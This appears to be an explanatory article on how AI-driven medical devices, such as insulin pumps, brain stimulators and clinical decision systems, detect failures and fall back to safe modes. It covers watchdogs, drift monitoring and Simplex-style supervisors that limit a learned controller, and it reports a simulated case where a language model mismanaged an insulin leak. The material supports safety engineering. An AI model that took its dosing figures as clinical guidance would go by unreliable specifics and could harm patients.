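# Fallback design for medical devices when their AI components stop, fail or refuse

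## What is graceful degradation in a medical device that uses AI?

Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps, so that a fault leaves the patient with reduced but safe treatment. The term comes from general engineering. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023), for example, describes shutting down a vehicle's less important programs to keep the important ones running. Medical manufacturers face a similar problem now that they use algorithms to adjust treatment in implants and drug pumps and to advise on treatment in hospital systems. Each product needs a plan for when its algorithm stops, goes wrong or gives no answer.

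The right fallback plan depends on who or what is left to treat the patient. If a decision-support screen goes blank, the doctor loses a source of advice but can still examine the patient, order tests and prescribe. A pacemaker or brain stimulator treats the patient directly, so if it stops working, the patient may go untreated until someone notices and repairs or replaces it.

Deep brain stimulation gives some idea of how dangerous it can be when a device stops delivering treatment. Electrodes in the brain deliver electrical pulses that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The German Society of Neurology's *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* describes a potentially life-threatening syndrome that can follow within hours to days when a long-treated patient's stimulator fails. Patients can barely move, develop a fever and lose control of bodily functions such as blood pressure.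 The evidence comes from case reports and small series, which tend to overrepresent the worst outcomes. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients After Cessation* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) covers a cohort of 210 patients, 28 of whom had a stimulator battery shut down. Most of the 28 had at worst a passing increase in symptoms, but three needed intensive care. That is 1.4% of the cohort but about one in nine of the patients with a shutdown. The second figure matters more for fallback design, though with three cases neither is precise. No AI failed in these cases, but losing the treatment can have these effects whatever the cause.

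### The devices and the loop they share

Four kinds of device are common in this field, and they overlap. Implants such as pacemakers work inside the body for years. Closed-loop neurostimulators record nerve or brain activity and adjust their pulses in response. Automated drug delivery covers insulin pumps that respond to glucose sensor readings, and hospital machines that adjust the dose of an anaesthetic or a blood-pressure drug. Clinical decision systems read scans, rank patients by risk or answer questions, and leave a person to decide what to do.

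The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the basic control loop in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). A sensor measures something in the patient. An algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates an adjustment. An actuator, such as a pump or a pulse generator, delivers the treatment. The patient is the last element of the loop, because the sensor measures the body's response and the cycle starts again. In an insulin system, the algorithm raises the pump's rate when a glucose reading is above the target. The extra insulin lowers the glucose, and the algorithm lowers the rate after a later reading.

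Disturbances can enter at any point. A meal, a change of posture or a second drug may alter the patient's response, and noise may corrupt the reading. The sensor also often measures a proxy for the quantity that matters. FDA gives the example of oxygen therapy for newborns, where continuous blood-gas measurement may be impossible. The device then has to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation from outside the body. If the estimate is wrong, an algorithm can work as designed and still deliver the wrong amount.

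This kind of control is called closed loop: the device measures the patient and adjusts treatment by itself. An open-loop device delivers treatment at a preset or manually chosen level, without automatically adjusting it based on measurements. Clinical decision systems are not closed loop by themselves, because a clinician, rather than an actuator, acts on their output. The clinician can act as a safeguard, but only by checking the advice before following it.

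### Which products learn and which follow rules

FDA distinguishes several ways of building the algorithm in the middle of the loop. Engineers can derive it from a mathematical model of the body, write it as rules, such as a decision table taken from clinical guidelines, or use machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from training data. The choice affects how well people can understand the controller and which methods can verify it. An engineer can trace a bad dose to a particular line of a decision table, but can seldom trace one to a particular part of a trained neural network.

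Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation, which FDA approved in February 2025, uses a threshold controller, although its marketing makes it sound like a system that learns. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes the algorithm, and nothing in that description involves machine learning. The implant measures the strength of brain activity between 8 and 30 Hz near the electrode. In single-threshold mode, stimulation rises when the signal is above a set value and falls when it is below. Dual-threshold mode has an upper and a lower value, and stimulation holds steady while the signal stays between them. Clinicians set the minimum and maximum current for each patient. "Adaptive" means that the strength of stimulation follows the recorded brain signal, whereas continuous stimulation runs at fixed settings.

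Commercial insulin systems also rest on conventional control. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* lists three classes of algorithm in products on the market:

- Model predictive control forecasts glucose from sensor readings, the insulin already given and other variables, and sets delivery from the forecast.
- Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control responds to the present distance from the target, the accumulated past error and the speed of change.
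- Fuzzy logic imitates the decisions that diabetes clinicians would make in response to the same readings.

PID control is simple and transparent, but *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* points out that it can respond only after glucose has left the target, which makes it slow after a meal. Versions that use machine learning are still in development. Manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms proprietary, so outsiders have to rely on published descriptions.

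Machine learning is much more common in clinical decision systems, especially software that reads medical images and, more recently, products built on language models. These products mostly advise, and have had less need of a fallback in the engineering sense. The devices with the most developed fallbacks mostly run conventional control software. Some lessons from those devices apply easily to machine learning, because a disconnected sensor deprives a neural network of input just as it does a threshold rule. It is much less clear that experience with threshold rules prepares designers for a learned controller that is used on a patient unlike any in its training data.

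The rules leave the same gap. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) includes neural networks in the scope of its closed-loop standard, IEC 60601-1-10, part of *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). But FDA's guidance makes no specific recommendations on the machine-learning aspects of a controller's design. Instead, it asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, and to discuss the design and test plan with FDA.

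### Four events that need different responses

**The algorithm halts.** The program crashes, the power fails, or a connection drops, and no new instruction reaches the pump. This is usually the easiest failure to detect, because an expected output doesn't arrive. If the patient depends on the treatment, something else has to supply it within the time the patient can go without it.

**The algorithm runs but is wrong.** A drifting sensor, a programming error or an unusual patient may cause wrong outputs that look normal. The device keeps running, so nothing alerts people to the problem, and they may not check for one because of what FDA calls automation bias, the tendency to believe automated output without checking it. A closed-loop device can even hide a patient's decline. FDA describes one that holds a vital sign steady by changing the therapy more and more. On an ordinary monitor, the falling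 value would have set off an alarm, but here the value never falls, and staff may miss that the patient is getting worse. The device first needs an independent check on its output, along with limits on how much harm a wrong output can do before anyone finds it.

**The algorithm withholds an output.** A model may abstain because its confidence is too low or the case lies outside its scope. A language model may also refuse a request because it lacks competence or because of a safety rule. Restarting the software won't help, since nothing has broken. The clinician needs a reason and another way to get an answer. Sometimes the system should have answered, an error called over-refusal. If a closed-loop controller withholds a dose instruction, the pump still has to run at some rate or stop, so for the patient an abstention amounts to the controller halting.

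**Someone may have tampered with the device.** FDA lists cybersecurity threats among the hazards that manufacturers of closed-loop devices should consider. Tampering may cause a halt or wrong output, as other faults do, but it needs a different remedy because the device's readings and status messages are no longer good evidence of its condition. Returning to stored settings is safe only if those settings are intact. Staff may have to act on suspicion alone while the patient still needs the treatment.

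### Fallback modes, and when "off" is safe

FDA uses the definition of a fallback mode in clause 3.11 of IEC 60601-1-10, which is the state a closed-loop device enters when it stops automatic control because it has detected a fault. An algorithm error that no check detects will therefore never trigger a fallback. The definition doesn't specify what the state should be, so it could be off, manual control or an open-loop setting. In FDA's example of an open-loop setting, a drug pump that loses its sensor alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate.

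Two older engineering terms describe the choice. A fail-safe device moves to a harmless state after a fault, often by turning off, while a fail-operational device keeps delivering its essential function. *Security and Interoperable Medical Device Systems, Part 2* (Vasserman, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2012) uses "fail-safe" for both, so a fail-safe device stops if stopping won't harm the patient and continues if the treatment is crucial. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) is much stricter, and counts a system as fail-operational only if it stays safe and its available performance is at least the nominal level (p_a ≥ p_nom). A system that stays safe but performs below that level (p_a < p_nom) is fail-degraded, like a car engine in "limp home" mode that can finish the trip at reduced speed. Many medical fallbacks would count as fail-degraded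 by that standard. The looser sense of fail-operational, in which the essential function continues even if less well, fits medical devices better, because a fixed dose that keeps a patient stable is useful even when an adjusted dose would be better.

Whether a device can switch off without harm depends on what the treatment does and what happens without it. An X-ray scanner that shuts down stops emitting radiation, and the patient can have the scan later. Vasserman and colleagues put pumps for patient-controlled pain relief in the same group, because a pump that stops leaves the patient in pain but cannot deliver an overdose. The blood pump of a heart-lung machine is the opposite case, because it does the work of the patient's heart while it runs. Brain stimulation lies between these cases. Most patients in the battery study got through an interruption, but a few became dangerously ill, and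 there was no reliable way to predict which patients would. When a patient pauses the adaptive mode of Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, the device reverts to a fixed level of stimulation that the clinician has programmed. This shows that a device can stop automatic control and continue treatment, although a pause chosen by the user is not evidence of how the implant handles a fault.

How long a failure goes unnoticed also matters. Vasserman and colleagues distinguish "fail-loud" devices, whose failure sets off an alarm, from "fail-quiet" ones, whose failure does not. They suggested an additional regulatory class for devices that might cause permanent harm if they malfunction unnoticed for longer than a set time, with 15 minutes as an example. Their reasoning is sound, because a dangerous failure is much less dangerous if someone is sure to learn of it while there is still time to act.

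### Risk, single faults and recalls

Device regulation treats these judgements as questions of risk. ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A rare but fatal failure may therefore deserve more attention than a frequent nuisance. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers must set their own objective criteria. They must also consider the risks that their safety measures introduce. A fallback mode is one such measure. Recalls over Safety Mode, a pacemaker backup state that does not use machine learning, have shown that a fallback can itself cause harm.

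*Functional safety*, a guide for manufacturers from the consultancy Johner Institute, quotes the single-fault requirements of IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. A single fault condition exists when one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present. In that condition, the device must remain free of unacceptable risk throughout its expected service life and maintain its essential performance, which is the performance needed to avoid unacceptable risk. For a heart-lung machine, that includes pumping blood at the specified rate, so a machine that shut off after a single fault would not meet the standard.

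This scheme suits hardware better than software. Hardware parts wear out at random, so a second identical part is a sensible backup. Software faults are systematic, which means two identical copies of a program will make the same mistake on the same input. Johner Institute therefore recommends diversity, such as using separate development teams or different programming languages. It also advises designers to treat a fault as part of normal operation if they cannot detect it or estimate its probability. For a learned model, the manufacturer would then have to assume that some wrong outputs will get through, and design the rest of the device to be safe despite them. Having the device switch itself off more often is not an easy solution either, because Johner Institute warns that this can put patients at greater risk.

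When a problem surfaces after sale, the usual remedy is a recall, a word that misleads many patients. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* covers two kinds of action. A correction deals with the problem where the device is, perhaps by adjusting its settings or changing its label. A removal takes the device away. A recalled implant may well stay in the body, because surgery to take it out carries a risk that doctor and patient have to weigh against the risk of leaving it in. Companies start most recalls voluntarily, and FDA then assigns each one a class according to the danger:

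| Recall class | What FDA expects the product could cause |
|---|---|
| Class I | A reasonable chance of serious health problems or death |
| Class II | A temporary or reversible health problem, or a slight chance of serious health problems or death |
| Class III | Unlikely to cause any health problem or injury |

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, uses nearly the same wording, but has "reasonable probability" where FDA's public page has "reasonable chance". Recalls are numbered in the opposite order from devices, so Class I is the most serious recall but Class III is the highest-risk device category. A pacemaker, for example, is a Class III device and can be subject to a Class I recall.

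## How can a device tell that its AI component has failed?

An undetected fault never triggers a fallback mode, so designers usually combine several checks, hoping one will catch what another misses. Most of these checks are older than machine learning and work just as well on conventional control software.

### Missing signals

The simplest check is a watchdog timer, a countdown that the main program has to restart at regular intervals. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the countdown reaches zero, and separate circuitry restarts the processor or starts the fallback mode. A lost-communication check similarly treats the link as broken if no sensor reading arrives within a set time. The FDA lists delays within the system as a hazard alongside communication failure, because an old reading can lead to a wrong dose even if every message eventually arrives.

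Instructions that expire also protect patients. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental insulin system that recalculates the dose every five minutes, with each command setting the pump's rate for only 30 minutes. If the software stops, its last command lapses within half an hour. However, a watchdog checks only that a program is running, so a neural network that produces absurd doses on schedule will still pass.

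### Bad readings and excessive doses

Software can also check the sensor data and reject a reading that is missing, too noisy or outside the possible range. For neurostimulators, *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) gives electrode impedance (resistance to current) and device temperature as examples of other things to monitor. It advises leaving automatic control when it is unclear whether the stimulation is appropriate. This requires less evidence than proving a fault, which is sensible if the fallback is a safe fixed setting.

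Some false readings look exactly like real events. When a person lies on a glucose sensor, the pressure can cause a "compression low", in which the reading falls but the person's blood glucose does not. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report, describes a child whose automated insulin system responded to these false lows by reducing or suspending insulin, after which the child's glucose frequently rebounded to a high level. The problem doesn't depend on machine learning. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), which tests a learned controller in simulation, notes that glucose controllers in general often mistake compression lows for real lows.

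A second kind of measurement can expose an error in the first. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models as insulin controllers on simulated patients. In one run the sensor read about 94 mg/dL, a healthy level, while a fingerstick test showed 50, which is dangerously low. The controller gave carbohydrate. The next morning it requested another fingerstick test and found the same discrepancy.

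Limits on a device's output can reduce the harm from an error even when its cause is unknown. FDA suggests limiting the dose, how fast it changes, and the total delivered over time, including any amount the body has not yet responded to. The NeuroPace RNS, an epilepsy implant with conventional seizure detection, delivers at most five consecutive treatments for one detected event, and clinicians also set a daily maximum. Limits can also help detect faults, and FDA suggests warning the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. But fixed limits are crude, because an insulin limit high enough to cover a large dinner also permits a dangerous dose overnight.

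### Comparison with a simpler model

GlucOS sets limits that change with the patient's condition. When a glucose reading arrives, a neural network and a simple PID controller each calculate a dose. The software adds up the differences between their doses over the past three hours. While the total stays within an allowance, the pump delivers the network's dose. If the total exceeds the allowance, the software trims the network's dose to fit within it.

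Over a long enough period, all correct algorithms should deliver about the same total insulin, because the body needs a certain amount to use the glucose it receives. They differ mainly in timing, so GlucOS lets the network run ahead by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without food. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour (an invented figure), the limit is 3 units. If the network doses for a meal that never comes, the limit caps the excess, and the body's own glucose production should use it up over the next three hours. Glucose may still go low in the meantime.

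GlucOS also compares its calculations with the patient's actual response. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than calculated, the system stops insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. This check can catch problems outside the software, such as exercise or a pump that delivers insulin straight into a vein.

A similar comparison can reveal that insulin isn't arriving. Pumps can measure pressure in the tubing, but *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many faults in the infusion set, the tube and needle under the skin, never trigger the pressure alarm. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes a conventional detector that looks for the effect on glucose instead. On the data its developers used for tuning, it caught 71.8%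 of failures with 0.28 false alarms a day, or one every three and a half days. Users are supposed to change the set about that often anyway, but the same error rate would be much less acceptable if each alarm interrupted treatment.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned model usually produces an output for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection attempts to recognise such inputs, for example by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation.

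A device needs a way to detect AI failure because models can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2019 competition in which the best skin-image algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images chosen to be more like clinical practice. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 algorithms, which found that 81% lost accuracy on outside data.

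An out-of-distribution warning, which flags inputs unlike the training data, can lead the model to abstain. But the model may be right about an unusual patient and wrong about an image that resembles thousands it was trained on, so this check is a poor substitute for checking the output itself.

### When the patients change

The patient population can change without any single input looking strange. Hospitals had this problem in 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts that April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

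*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The case therefore doesn't prove that the model had failed, but it does show that a hospital may need to switch off a model before anyone knows whether its outputs are wrong. Nurses noticed the change here, although an automatic count of alerts could also have detected it.

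A slow decline in performance is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect of using a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 on intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 have sepsis, the model misses one more case and raises seven more false alarms than it did originally. Ward staff are unlikely to notice a change of that size if it happens over several years.

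Drift monitoring is meant to find such changes without waiting for patients' outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025) tried it on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their method runs data from an earlier group of patients and a recent group through a trained classifier. A statistical test then flags any difference between the two sets of outputs that is too large to put down to chance. They repeated the comparison daily on the latest 14 days of data.

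The monitor detected differences in patients' ages and in admissions from nursing homes, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two laboratory tests. An upgrade to a third test produced no detectable shift. The pandemic data as a whole showed no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

All of this was simulated on past records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a study of retinal images, likewise recommends that, before live use, its methods be tested on shifts that a deployed product has encountered. Even a perfect drift monitor would work too slowly to protect an individual patient from a bad dose. It is useful for alerting a hospital or manufacturer that a model needs investigation.

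### Supervisory layers and the Simplex architecture

Something has to act on the results of these checks. In a closed-loop device this is the job of a supervisory layer, separate logic that watches the main algorithm, limits it and decides when to change modes. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, also known as a form of runtime assurance, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. They work together as follows:

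1. The high-performance controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the patient safe after that action.
3. If it could, the device carries out the action. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
4. When the patient's condition is safe and stable again, the monitor may return control to the high-performance controller.

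Let *x* be the patient's present state and *R* the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the patient safe. The monitor accepts an action *a* only if the predicted next state, *f*(*x*, *a*), lies within *R*. A patient with a normal glucose reading of 120 mg/dL may already be outside *R* after a very large insulin dose, because no controller can remove the insulin. The state must therefore include insulin that is still acting, and the monitor must check each dose before the pump delivers it.

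This design appeals to manufacturers because safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller, so they could retrain the network without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems does not deliver this benefit. The design also limits performance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a study of mobile robots, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that the high-performance controller gets only as much freedom as the certified safe region allows. In medicine, a proof about the simple controller is harder to rely on because *R* depends on the patient's physiology, which engineers cannot model nearly as precisely as the mechanics of a robot.

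### Medical applications

GlucOS resembles Simplex but trims the network's doses instead of switching the network off. Venugopalan and colleagues tested it on 21 simulated patients and also tried a deliberately faulty model that gave ten times the proper dose. The table shows the average share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Controller in GlucOS | Time in range |
|---|---|
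| Simple PID controller alone | 82.48% |
| Neural network alone | 88.44% |
| Neural network with limits | 86.84% |
| Faulty model alone | 0% |
| Faulty model with limits | 78.22% |

In simulation, the limits reduced a good network's performance by less than two percentage points and turned a lethal failure into acceptable control. Evidence outside simulation is thin. When the paper appeared, only one person had used the full system for insulin delivery. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, also uncovered nine bugs in the project's software, all in seemingly minor parts such as user settings rather than in the core algorithms.

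In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested learned insulin controllers on new patients. They trained the controllers with eight algorithms, using a single simulated patient for each combination of age group and diabetes type. On unseen patients, seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, and the eighth had performed badly from the start. Training on one patient makes this a severe test, but it shows that meeting a safety target in training does not guarantee safety for new patients.

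Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield", which forecasts glucose for each candidate action and makes the risky ones less likely to be chosen. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never too high by more than ε. If the shield used ε as its safety margin and rejected every action whose forecast drops below 70 + ε, the true glucose after an accepted action would stay at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The actual shield only discourages risky actions, so the guarantee does not cover any it lets through with a forecast below 70 + ε.

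In simulated type 2 patients with pumps, the shield added about 14 percentage points of time in range for two of the stronger controllers. Gains in type 1 patients were smaller, at most about 8 points, and two weak controllers did slightly worse. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did more harm than good. It corrected high glucose too aggressively, then recommended food to treat the resulting low, and glucose rose again. Even a simple backup needs testing on the patients it is supposed to protect. The forecasting shield relies on a neural network, which may also fail on unusual patients.

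Other recent designs put the safety check in different places. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a system that checks each dose from a learned controller against safety limits before delivery. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) describes a lightweight controller that has glucose bounds built in and needs no learning, which might make it a candidate for the simple controller in a Simplex design.

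### Why silent errors last

A device can easily tell that its AI component has halted, but a silent error is harder to detect because its symptoms usually have several innocent explanations. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a teenage girl's infusion site leaked, letting only 15% of her insulin through. The language model controlling her insulin, Claude Opus 5.5, repeatedly attributed her high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs. It replaced the infusion set about 12.75 hours after the leak began, and delivery recovered. The leak returned twice, but the model kept ordering more insulin and never replaced the set again. Her glucose was in the study's narrow target range 10.65% of the time, compared with 44.56% under OpenAPS, a conventional open-source controller. Yet the model scored slightly better than OpenAPS across all 212 tasks, so a good average score can hide a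 failure like this one.

More frequent checks helped less than better information. In another simulated leak, when the model had only device readings and its own records, making decisions every 15 minutes instead of every two hours raised its score from 51.6 to 62.1 out of 100. With hourly decisions, adding meal records and written reports about the patient's situation raised the score from 55.2 to 98.4. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the difference is large and makes sense, because checking ambiguous readings more often doesn't make them clearer.

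### The price of false alarms

Making every check more sensitive can cause too many false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. A device checks itself every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and every alarm starts the fallback mode, so the device averages 288 × 0.005 = 1.44 needless fallbacks a day. Real faults occur once in 100 days, and the check catches 95% of them. Over 100 days, the device therefore averages 144 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so only about 0.7% of alarms are real.

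A common remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent of each other, the improvement is enormous:

| Alarms required in a row | Needless fallbacks per 100 days | Real faults caught without further delay | Share of fallbacks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 95% | 0.7% |
| Two | 0.72 | 90% | 56% |
| Three | 0.0036 | 86% | Over 99% |

Each extra check adds a five-minute delay. A lasting fault that is missed at first will probably trigger the rule a little later, but an intermittent one may never trigger it.

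However, false alarms are often not independent. A person who sleeps on a glucose sensor for half an hour may cause six in a row. If the 144 false alarms in the example came in groups of six, all 24 groups would meet the three-in-a-row rule and trigger a fallback. Only about one fallback in 25 would then be a response to a real failure. Requiring three alarms in a row filters out random noise, but identifying a lasting sensor error requires a different kind of evidence, such as a fingerstick test.

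Real glucose alarms are also wrong more often when the event they detect is rarer. In *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, laboratory measurements confirmed 55.1% of alerts for glucose below 70 mg/dL, but only 5 of 42 alerts for glucose below 54 mg/dL, which is rarer. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* lists frequent and inaccurate alarms as causes of alarm fatigue, in which users stop responding properly. Needless fallbacks therefore interrupt good treatment and lead people to ignore the warnings that matter.

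For any one detector, a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. A better detector can reduce both. *Performance of continuous glucose monitoring-based meal detection algorithms in young healthy adults* compares programs that detect meals, a different task with the same trade-off. The program with the most false alarms (2.39 a day) took about 59 minutes to detect a meal, while the one with the fewest (0.38 a day) took about 44 minutes.

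Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Kwon and colleagues turned off their shield's forecasts when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because noise there caused repeated needless corrections, but this also removed the check just where glucose is becoming dangerously low. The staged response in GlucOS seems safer. At the first large mismatch it stops insulin, which is easy to reverse, and it waits two hours before handing dosing to the user. This delay is possible only because a person can usually go without pumped insulin for a couple of hours, and there would be no time for it if the device were the blood pump of a heart-lung machine.

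## What should take over when the AI component stops?

A closed-loop device that detects a fault can stop delivery, hold the last value, return to a preset open-loop level, switch to a simpler controller or a backup sensor, or hand control to a person. Designers often combine these, for instance by running a pump at a preset rate until a nurse arrives. The examples in this section come from conventional control software, but designers face the same choices with a machine-learned controller, because the pump still has to do something when the controller stops sending instructions.

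### Stopping delivery

Stopping makes sense when too much treatment is more dangerous than a period with none. IEC gives the example of a pump that stops an opioid or sedative infusion when the patient's breathing rate or blood oxygen falls too low. If the pump only stops the infusion or slows it by a preset amount, it is not a closed-loop controller under IEC 60601-1-10, so the standard does not cover it. It counts as a closed-loop controller if the same measurement can also restart the infusion.

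A stop of this kind also needs a working sensor. The insulin trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* provided two stops. The control algorithm suspended insulin when sensor glucose was at or below 77 mg/dL or falling quickly. If the algorithm lost contact with the pump, the pump's own low-glucose feature could still interrupt delivery, at a threshold initially set to 70 mg/dL. Both stops relied on the same glucose sensor. If it failed, neither could work, and the pump was to return to its preprogrammed insulin rate within 30 minutes.

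Stopping the drug is a much worse fallback for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, because the patient's pressure may collapse without them. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) associates time spent at low pressure with organ injury, surgical complications and death.

### Holding the last value

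A device can hold the last dose, so that the pump keeps running at its latest rate, or hold the last reading, so that the algorithm keeps calculating new doses from an old measurement. Felippe and colleagues accept a held reading only for very short gaps. Over a longer gap, the unchanging value makes the patient look stable when nobody knows whether they are.

Held readings are especially risky with PID control, because part of the dose depends on accumulated error. Suppose the target for mean blood pressure is 65 mmHg and the sensor fails just after reading 60 (all numbers invented). Every minute adds another 5 to the accumulated error, so after ten minutes it has grown by 50. If the controller adds 0.1 mL an hour to the infusion for each unit of accumulated error, the rate has risen by 5 mL an hour without any new measurement. Engineers call this integral windup and can prevent it by freezing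 the accumulated error while the reading is missing.

Holding the last dose avoids windup, but that dose may have been a reaction to something brief, such as a surgeon's incision. Holding it may therefore be reasonable for a minute or two but not for several hours.

It seems safer to notify the clinician after a set number of minutes without a reading than after a set number of missed readings. For systems that rely on an arm cuff, Felippe and colleagues recommend notifying the clinician when two consecutive measurements are unavailable. Cuffs may measure every minute or every five minutes, so the last good reading could be two to ten minutes old by then. A change in the infusion rate of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, takes three to five minutes to work, so with five-minute readings it could take effect before the clinician is notified.

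### Returning to a preset level

All current closed-loop insulin systems return to the user's preset basal rate if automatic control fails, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues, 2025). This rate supplies background insulin, about 30% to 50% of the daily total. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a trial protocol, explains that this change is made within 30 minutes of losing the sensor to limit both underdelivery and overdelivery.

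The fallback is only as good as the preset rate, which clinicians may leave unchanged for months between visits. While the automation works, it may also hide a bad setting by correcting for it. Gasca Garcia and colleagues studied records from 12 adults with type 1 diabetes, excluding periods that meals seemed to affect. The typical hourly change in glucose ranged from a fall of 25.5 mg/dL to a rise of 46 mg/dL. Three hours of rising at 46 mg/dL per hour would take someone from a healthy 120 mg/dL to 258. The study also classed the basal rate as wrong in 99.3% of the hourly values, but this figure is not very informative because the target was no change in glucose at all.

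Even a well-chosen level cannot respond to changes in the patient. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) points out that a manually set ventilator becomes an open-loop system when no clinician is present. It keeps delivering the same breaths even if the patient's lungs get worse. A preset level is therefore best suited to a stable patient or a short wait.

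### Using a simpler controller or a backup sensor

If the algorithm has failed but the sensor still works, a simpler controller can keep adjusting treatment, as in Simplex switching, and it may not perform any worse. Felippe and colleagues describe two rule-based systems for controlling blood pressure during caesarean sections. The original chose between two drugs based on the patient's blood pressure and heart rate. Its successor also changed the speed of each injection based on whether pressure was rising or falling. This was meant to speed up recovery, but the typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, and blood pressure oscillated more.

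This probably happened because the newer system reacted to noise in finger-sensor readings. A device may therefore need to switch to a less reactive controller when its signal gets worse, even if the main algorithm is working as designed. Felippe and colleagues recommend switching automatically once signal quality or delay crosses a set limit.

If the sensor has failed, the device needs another source of measurements. In *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, a trial with critically ill patients, the algorithm used hourly reference glucose measurements whenever sensor readings were missing. The loop stayed closed, but the algorithm received new measurements much less often.

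A slower sensor can make a good controller unstable, because the controller may correct the same error again before the first correction shows up in the readings. The delay between a change in blood pressure and the effect of treatment can be 10 to 30 seconds with a pressure sensor inside an artery, but it is two to four minutes with an arm cuff. The device therefore needs more cautious dosing rules when it relies on a backup cuff. It also needs a rule for what to do when its two sensors disagree.

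A third option is to estimate the missing measurement with a model of the patient. *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that Medtronic suggested the FDA guidance mention backup sensors or "state estimation" for sensor failures. The final guidance, as quoted in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023), mentions backup sensors but has "fallback modes" in place of "state estimation". An estimate might cover a short gap in measurement, but it cannot reveal bleeding that begins after the sensor fails.

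### Handing control to a person

Manual control may be the best option left when the AI component stops, though it is seldom as good as working automation. A clinician can examine the patient and use information that no sensor provides. But clinicians take time to respond, and constant use of automation may have weakened their skills. Felippe and colleagues say the typical response to low blood pressure under manual control takes more than two minutes. They also cite observational data in which norepinephrine infusions were outside the target range for about half of treatment time.

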